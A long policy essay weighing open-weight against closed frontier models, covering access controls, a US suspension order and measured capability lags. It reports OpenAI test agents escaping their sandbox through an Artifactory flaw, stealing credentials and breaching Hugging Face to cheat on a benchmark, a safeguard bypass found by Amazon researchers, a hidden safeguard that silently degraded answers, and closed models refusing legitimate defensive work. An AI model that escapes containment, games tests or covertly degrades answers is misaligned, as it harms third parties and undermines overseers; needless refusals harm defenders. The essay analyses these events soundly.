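A criminal whom Anthropic bans can download a model that nobody monitors. Anthropic itself supplied evidence for this objection in June 2026, while defending Fable 5 against the charge that users could bypass its safeguards. It found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found after the bypass. One of these models was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. This suggests that the bypass did little harm, but also that blocking those requests in Fable 5 had added little protection, since anyone could have sent them to Kimi K2.7.

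Advocates can reply that many attackers have not switched to open-weight models. A foreign intelligence service has the money and expertise to run its own models. Yet the Chinese and Russian groups both used Claude, whose American developer could read their requests. Presumably Claude was better or more convenient than the alternatives. As long as that remains true, monitoring will catch people who could in theory have avoided it.

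This reply becomes weaker as open-weight models improve. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argues that some open-weight models have come close to the best closed ones on cyber tests, although closed models keep an advantage in the hardest exploitation work. It adds that the operator's skill and the software built around a model matter a great deal. The Chinese group mostly used ordinary, freely available hacking tools, which Claude coordinated, so a somewhat weaker model might have been enough for parts of that campaign. Bans may also push attackers towards open-weight models, which they can run without being monitored.

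### Privacy

Logging lets a company read its customers' work, which might include unpublished research, legal documents or a bank's source code. Governments might also want to see that work. Forrester, a research firm, warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become "adjacent concepts".

Anthropic responded in September with a system that keeps the records in cloud storage under the customer's control. Automated checks still look for misuse, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 companies and says it gives them complete privacy. The system should work well against stolen accounts and dishonest employees, because the customer wants to catch those too. It offers less protection if the customer itself is misusing the model.

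The system was not ready in September, and Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without any data retention until it was ready. Three months earlier, the company had required 30 days of retention for everyone. It may have judged these customers low-risk, but the change also shows that monitoring depends on what customers will tolerate, especially when a competitor or an open-weight model offers them more privacy.

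### Companies write the entry rules

A hosted model's developer decides who counts as a defender. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what someone can do if they are wrongly refused. It found that companies set the rules case by case, and that some security researchers did not understand what kind of access they had received. Outside evaluators have a similar problem. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers should give them "appropriate access", but the code does not define the term.

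OpenAI anticipated this criticism. In April it promised to use objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and to automate more decisions. It said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain which checks caused it, and some regions are excluded altogether. An automated rule may be consistent but still unfair to a competent researcher who lacks the required documents or lives in an excluded region.

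Shevlane suggested having an independent body decide who gets access, which would address much of this problem. No such body runs Anthropic's or OpenAI's programmes. Both companies consult the US government. This brings some outside scrutiny to their decisions, but it also gives one government influence over who can use the models.

### The US order of 12 June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national". The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It cited national security but gave no details of the threat, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for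 everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor, that other public models could find them, and that defenders did such work every day. It argued that if governments recalled models over weaknesses of this size, no leading developer could release anything new.

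Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

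In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, advance copies of its misuse reports and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common way to score jailbreaks. Under the draft, a jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it needs and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure.

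Defenders of the order could call it a success for revocability because, when a flaw came to light, the developer withdrew the model, fixed the safeguard and restored access. But the order's terms did not fit the problem. An American criminal could have used the same bypass as a foreign one, and a cybersecurity team in London or Tokyo lost access even if it had never tried to bypass anything. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

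Before the June order, Anthropic had quarrelled with the Defense Department over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. RUSI presents the order as part of a wider effort by Washington to show that it can control AI companies. The Amazon report gives the order a security explanation as well, and the public evidence does not show which motive mattered more. Either way, users abroad learned that they could lose a leading American model overnight without being told why.

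People who had downloaded an open-weight model faced no such risk, an immunity that Shevlane's discussion of power left out. RUSI expects the order to encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. If they do, using the power to revoke access will reduce the number of people whose access can be revoked.

Anthropic still wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law could require the government to state its evidence, limit a suspension to the users or functions that cause the danger, and allow a quick appeal. The European Union's AI Act already gives officials a published legal basis for demanding access to models and evaluating them. The US executive order of 2 June relies instead on voluntary early access for the government, and keeps its threshold for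 covering models secret. In September, after the export controls had ended, Anthropic still offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, and was coordinating with the US government on when partners abroad could get access.

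## The case for open weights even near the frontier

Two days after the June order cut off users' access to Fable 5, security engineer Niels Provos argued in *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs* (2026) that companies should keep closed models out of customer-facing products. A product that calls a closed model every time someone uses it depends on prices, rules and access that the model's developer or a government can change overnight. Provos was willing to use closed models to write code, because programmers can review and keep the code.

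Some of the largest technology companies took a similar position on 24 July, a week after Kimi K3's debut. Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urges American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter had 235 signers by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon, Hugging Face and, after some delay, OpenAI.

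The letter's signers argued that open weights let hospitals, factories and small businesses adapt a model to their work, keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on one supplier. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models with "comparable capabilities". The letter covers cyberattacks but not biology, where Amodei expects attackers to gain most. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

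### Would a ban work if other countries kept publishing?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and let only a few partners use it. Some people feared what would happen once an open-weight equivalent appeared, and called for limits on open models. Nathan Lambert replied in the Interconnects newsletter with *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He argued that there is "no way to fully kill open models" and that a country that banned them would lose its influence over the technology, because developers elsewhere would carry on without it.

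Lambert also doubted that releasing a model's weights would make everyone dangerous. He guessed that running a model the size of Mythos would take about 100 Nvidia H100 processors and cost around $10,000 a day. He thought a release would give skilled attackers better tools, but would not mean "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". However, the hardware required depends on the size of the model, and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released four months later, needs far less.

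Lambert was also reassured by the lag between closed and open models, which he put at 6 to 18 months and expected to grow. But in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind. His essay therefore makes a stronger case for open weights some way behind the frontier than for open weights near it. He conceded that hacking might be a red line above which publishing a model becomes "morally grey".

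Sayash Kapoor, who had led the work on marginal risk, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a more political argument in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI was dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it targets harms not yet demonstrated, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order blocking a model's release could do all three.

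They also expect such measures to grow. AI has no scarce ingredient comparable to enriched uranium, so a government serious about keeping an ability scarce would have to restrict open weights, then APIs for capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan asked supporters of restriction where they would stop. They pointed out that the US government had once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later backed down, and encryption now protects online banking.

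Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They propose many of the same measures as Toner, along with security testing for schools and hospitals. They admit that restricting access might help in the short run, and that the US government is bad at the patient, many-sided work resilience requires. The second admission weakens their case. Hospitals that are slow to prepare may waste the few months gained by restricting access, but without those months they would be just as unprepared and attackers could reach them sooner.

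The futility argument also depends on other developers being able to keep up without help. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor, notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that volunteers can write open source software with little more than their time, while training a model takes expensive hardware and energy. If open-weight developers rely heavily on distillation, they partly depend on closed developers' spending. Limits on chips and distillation, which Amodei favours, could then slow open models without banning anyone from downloading them. But Artzi also suspects that Chinese industrial policy supports the open laboratories, and thinks this might decide the outcome whatever the Americans do.

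In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees that lawmakers should therefore leave open models alone. Restricting a model may be futile, but that doesn't make the model any safer, and a law that lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government learns about it, cannot deal with catastrophic risks.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The best evidence that defenders need models of their own comes from an accident in July 2026. The victim, Hugging Face, has a business that depends on open models, but its account agrees with OpenAI's published account on the main events.

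OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that it never intended to release. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the classifiers that guard its public products and made the models less likely to refuse, according to its disclosure of the incident (OpenAI, 2026). The models worked as agents in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an intermediary program, Artifactory.

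On 8 July, according to OpenAI's later technical report, agents began using an unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test they were taking and tried to cheat by getting them, though nobody had told them to attack the company. One agent found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them where the other agents could read them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, ran code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets, and copied four private code repositories.

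Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security alerts. Its staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they first sent the logs to leading closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published a month earlier, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the work in hours, when it would usually take days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

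When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew who was responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was also affected, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. It told the public on 21 July.

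A fuller report from Hugging Face on 27 July identified the models that had refused to help investigate the attack as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Their safeguards were on, whereas the models that carried out the attack came from another company and had their safeguards off.

### What defenders could do with a closed model

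Hugging Face concluded that companies should choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Andrew Ng went further. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026), he describes asking Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check his own open source project for security flaws. Both declined to finish, so his team used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng could see no security benefit in preventing people from finding flaws in their own code.

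A security professional quoted by SC Media still uses Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly refuse to examine exploit code. This works only until Anthropic retires the model, whereas someone who has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep using it as long as they have hardware to run it.

Advocates of structured access can answer that developers can solve this by giving such defenders better access to closed models. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack, and in September Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws. Anthropic's change would have helped Ng more clearly than Hugging Face, whose logs contained working attack code. A company would also have to apply to each developer before an attack, and many small companies won't think to do so until they need access. Even with the right approval, Hugging Face could not have used a closed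 model while keeping its credentials and logs entirely on its own machines.

The incident gives less support to open weights at the frontier, because GLM-5.2 was not the best model available but could still analyse an attack led by a prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the record of an attack may be easier than carrying one out. Defenders have a stronger claim to the most capable models when they want to find new flaws before attackers do, but finding new flaws is also the ability that attackers want most.

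Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders usually have the advantage when both sides have the same tool. Fuzzers and similar programs have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and they became standard defensive tools even though anyone could download them. But while Hugging Face has the expert staff and powerful computers to defend itself with an open model, a school or small hospital does not. Kapoor and Narayanan count such institutions among those at real risk, and publishing a model helps them only if somebody else uses it on their behalf.

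### Whether open weights spread power

Elizabeth Seger was the lead author of the 2023 paper arguing that some future models would be too dangerous to publish. In October 2026 she called preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This doesn't show that she changed her position, since Seger and colleagues had already listed decentralised control of AI among the advantages of openness in 2023, and someone can think an argument is good without thinking it outweighs the danger.

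The market is concentrated. Three providers account for about 88 per cent of the API use in American companies' working products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, an AI company that signed the July letter. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, compares a market where the best models are always closed to feudalism, because workers and small businesses "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies".

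Provos gives an example of what a provider can do with this power. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed in its documentation a safeguard against people using the model to develop rival frontier models. Unlike the safeguards for hacking and biology, this one would take effect without notifying the user. It would make Fable 5 less effective at the task, for example by altering the user's prompt. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After protests, the company replaced it within days with a visible switch to an older model.

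Provos compares the original safeguard to a compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) that secretly produces faulty results whenever the code is for a competing compiler. A user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the cause is a bad prompt, chance or a hidden rule. Provos had no evidence that the safeguard ever affected his work, but he avoided using Fable 5 on important code.

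He also attributes the June order to concentration. The chief executive of Amazon, which is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models, reportedly called senior officials about the report by Amazon's researchers. Customers had no part in the decision. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took the episode as a warning against relying on a few American providers. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (Ng, 2026) describes Anthropic's restrictions and the government's order as two demonstrations of the same power.

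Provos claims too much when he calls open weights auditable. He complains that customers can't read the weights that hold a closed model's values, but people who download trillions of weights can't read them either. They can, however, test the model more thoroughly than a closed model's customers can, and be sure that the version they tested won't change. This immunity to change is missing from Shevlane's earlier reply about power, and a hosting company's promises can't fully replace it.

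Amodei answered the power argument on 15 August, in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed the technology's economics, which favour the developers with the most chips, rather than regulation. He thought publishing weights mostly shifts power to whoever owns the most computing hardware, roughly the same leading companies and perhaps the hardware makers. He thought fair institutions could do more than open weights, and compared them to courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

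Amodei's reply is sound about training, because downloading Kimi K3 does not give a person the means to build Kimi K4. It is weaker for people who only want to use a model. A business that dislikes one company's terms for hosting GLM-5.2 can move the model to another host or to its own machines, but Fable 5's customers could not do this in June. Amodei's comparison with courts also requires institutions that behave like courts, and the process behind the June order did not work the way a court does.

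Openness also benefits some people more than others. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that the open source movement set out to free computer users but freed software developers instead. Open weights may do the same. Provos can choose a model, fix its version and run it on his own hardware, but most people will use whatever their employer or an app provides.

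### Who profits, and from which position

Critics have long suspected that warnings about open models serve the companies that issue them. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported the Chinese espionage campaign, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules bent to protect established companies from competition (Fortune, 2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In August he said that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side thought it "too powerful to centralize".

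By August, Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025 (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). It was also preparing to list on the stock market, which it did in November. A free model as good as Fable 5 would make that income much harder to protect.

Critics can also argue that the level of capability considered too dangerous to release keeps rising. Lambert recalls that people called open weights extremely dangerous when OpenAI held back GPT-2 and again when it released GPT-4, and that both scares passed. The feared harm has also changed, from disinformation to biology to hacking. A sceptic might notice that the danger always seems to begin with models slightly more capable than those people can already download, and that these include the closed companies' best products.

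A more innocent explanation fits the record at least as well. Advocates of restrictions mostly moved toward openness, conceding in 2023 that existing models could stay public and limiting their demands to catastrophic abilities. A company that only wanted protection would have had little reason to make these concessions. A false alarm about GPT-2 is also not evidence of what a model can do in 2026, and Lambert himself finds the danger to computer systems far more tangible than the earlier fears. Still, people who have given two premature warnings should expect others to ask for test results before accepting a third.

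Amodei defended Anthropic by pointing to who its proposals would burden. The California safety law SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic also wants stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. In late July, Amodei and more than 1,300 other employees of AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. He would apply any slowdown only to the very best models, which would help challengers, including open-weight ones.

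These exemptions stop helping an open-weight developer as it nears the frontier. Amodei supports a reported government plan to test open-weight models once they get close. The same test is harder for an open-weight developer to pass, because a closed developer whose model fails can add a filter and try again, while users of an open model can delete the filter. Jeremy Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco inspects its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. But a restaurant that fails an inspection can clean its kitchen and reopen, and an open-weight developer may have no equivalent remedy. The extra burden may be justified because open models are harder to control, but it favours companies like Anthropic.

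The two sides are closer on testing than the argument about motives suggests. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release. Developers would then explain and document their own decisions. Amodei wants the government to be able to stop a model that fails, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* singles out that power as a restriction on open source.

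Supporters of open weights have their own interests. Artzi observes that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models, especially if none of them is strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models. Cloud companies can rent out computers to run open models, and businesses that buy AI want competition to lower the price. Lambert's Interconnects signed the letter, Provos develops software for running agents on models, including open ones, and academics such as Artzi need open models for their research. Artzi also discloses that he works for Google DeepMind.

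Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they earn money from closed models. The signatories asked the government not to restrict a market in which both companies also compete. The letter included no request that the companies publish their best models, so they gave up little by signing.

Scott Alexander, a blogger outside the AI industry who worries about superintelligent AI, is neutral on open weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he writes that he knows of no AI safety organisation that has made opposing them central to its work. He takes the power argument seriously, imagining a future in which people are either "free yeomen" with their own AI or "corporate serfs". He also thinks a campaign to ban open weights would fail now and be unnecessary later, because governments will act after the first serious attack.

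Alexander expects that first attack to be survivable, either a costly series of hacks or a biological attack that kills a few people. He acknowledges that AI might improve so quickly that the first attack is much worse. His plan has another weakness, because a ban would come too late to recover the copies that criminals had already downloaded.

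## How far open-weight models lag, and what sets the lag

Supporters of delay need to know how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones to judge how long defenders have to prepare. Supporters of open weights also need to know this to judge how much a restriction could achieve. Estimates vary widely, partly because people measure the lag differently.

### Counting the days

To measure the lag, analysts usually take an open-weight model's score on an index of ability and find the first closed model available to the public that scored at least as high. The lag is the number of days between that closed model's public release and the publication of the open model's weights. Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, because it puts old and new models on one scale.

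Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on that index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on 4 November. No open-weight model had done better by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag is therefore shortest on the day of a release and grows until the next one, which is what Mozilla means by a gap that "resets every release cycle".

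The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot had offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service from 23 October, and counting to that day gives a lag of 52 days. The later date is better for judging structured access because the model's weights were not available until then.

The 64-day lag applies only to the top of Kimi's capability range. Claude Fable 5 scored 323 on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed that score 148 days later. Defenders therefore had nearly five months to prepare for what Fable 5 could do, unless another open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3, reached that score before Kimi did.

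*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that a lag in days also doesn't show how far ahead the leaders are in ability. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If closed models improve faster, the gap in ability can grow even while open-weight models stay three months behind.

### Is the gap narrowing?

Raschka gives the lag at release for five prominent open-weight models:

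| Model | Weights published | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The three Chinese models come steadily closer to the frontier, but Llama 3.1 was almost as close in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro is now. Ergo has the longest lag, although it was only the best American open-weight model, not the best in the world. The lags of these five releases vary too much to establish a trend.

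The research group Epoch AI averages the lag over more models, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average. For January to May 2026, it put the average at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening of the gap.

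A one-month difference in lag is small compared with the uncertainty. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Google released Gemini 3 Pro three months after OpenAI released GPT-5, so a two-point error in Kimi's score could change its lag by months. Epoch AI's error range for that score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, wide enough to put Kimi K2.6 level with GPT-5.5, which was released three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of the error probably affects all models alike, which would make comparisons between them more reliable than the range suggests.

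Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task a model can complete. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted a lag of about 4.4 months to these data. It also found that the horizon doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag implies that closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

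*2<sup>4.4 / 5.5</sup> ≈ 1.74*

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so an open-weight model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of about 7 hours. Mozilla estimates that the horizons of open-weight models double every 3.9 months, which is faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in a little under a year. But these rates are a weak basis for a forecast, because Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction and Epoch AI found the gap widening slightly over part of the same period.

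*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research company SemiAnalysis, argues against drawing one continuous trend and divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. Each era began when a closed laboratory made an advance and pulled ahead, and others then worked out what it had done and copied it. The researchers tested each era's models on benchmarks from that era, because developers stop caring about a benchmark once most models do well on it. They found that in each new era, open-weight models caught up with the first closed model in half the time they had needed in the era before. This is the best evidence that the gap is narrowing, but it rests on only three eras and on the researchers' choice of models and benchmarks.

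### One model, five different lags

Governments have measured the lag most carefully in cybersecurity. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were candidates for the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when they were released.

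One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen needed only some technical background, while eight were suited to someone with ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

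The other part was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

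AISI concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It listed several limits:

- The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.
- AISI had fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so it considers that comparison weaker evidence.
- It did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.
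- The results do not show whether open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs would help if the model sometimes succeeds by luck, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

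The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's cyber ability level with that of Opus 4.6, as AISI had found on the narrow tasks. But across software, science, mathematics and cybersecurity combined, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The table compares these results with yaroslavvb's calculation from another Artificial Analysis index.

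| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| All benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

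The longest lag is about twice the shortest, even though all five results concern the same file of weights.

### Why the measurements differ

Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its general ability. CAISI's results suggest this happened with GLM-5.2. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, the model solved 75 per cent, against 81 per cent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a set CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

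PortBench may also be a different kind of test, since it requires models to rewrite whole programs in another language. Some public tests have become too easy to show which model is better. GLM-5.2 and the closed models all scored at least 95 per cent on CAISI's three sets of school mathematics problems.

The lag also depends on the length of the task. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, thinks AISI's results fit a wider pattern in which open-weight models look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. He also saw signs of benchmark tuning in Kimi K3. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, but other measurements support his view. Mozilla, which favours open models, reports that Kimi K3 nearly equalled GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal but clearly trailed Fable 5 on professional knowledge work. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text,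 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, reports two more long lags from autumn 2026. GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on the group's cyber index, and open-weight models were about 7 months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. For someone worried about serious cyberattacks, which take many steps, 6 to 7 months is probably a better estimate of the lag than Raschka's 64 days.

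All these measurements leave out models that laboratories have not released to the public. Raschka counts from the day the public could use a closed model, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same score earlier in private. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype involved in the July attack on Hugging Face. Counting from the day a capability first existed would give a longer lag, but the extra time helps other defenders only if the laboratory warns them or lets them use the model.

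### Chips and the cost of catching up

Developers with fewer chips can still catch up, because better methods keep reducing the computation that a given level of ability requires. A simple formula shows how long this should take. If the leader used *k* times as much computation as the follower can afford, and the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then:

*lag in years = log k / log g*

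Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5. The ratio *k* is therefore about 11. If *g* is 4, Amodei's rough guess from January 2025, the lag should be about 21 months. But Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5.

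*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind the United States, which is close to the formula's 21 months. Yet Chinese models have trailed by only a few months on most tests. The estimates of computation may be wrong, and benchmark tuning may explain part of the difference. Chinese developers may also have found better methods or learned from others' published research and models. American officials favour another explanation, that Chinese companies copied from American models.

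Access to chips still affects the lag. An October report by Reuters, carried in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), says US export controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them. By the formula above, doubling the leader's advantage in computation would add six months to the lag. But a bigger advantage is expensive to build and doesn't stop other developers from copying the leader's methods.

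### Distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale" distillation through large numbers of fraudulent accounts, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of the same practice, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

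In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

American companies also disagree about distillation. The July letter in defence of open weights asked policymakers not to confuse it with unlawful copying, and called for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with such copying, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. Every major laboratory uses distillation in some form, often to train a small model on the outputs of its own larger one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

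Distillation could explain much of the difference between the 21 months in the calculation and the lag that testers observe, but probably not all of it. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building websites within a day of its debut, and a model trained only to imitate another would be unlikely to overtake it. Nobody has published evidence that separates the effect of distillation from that of other methods.

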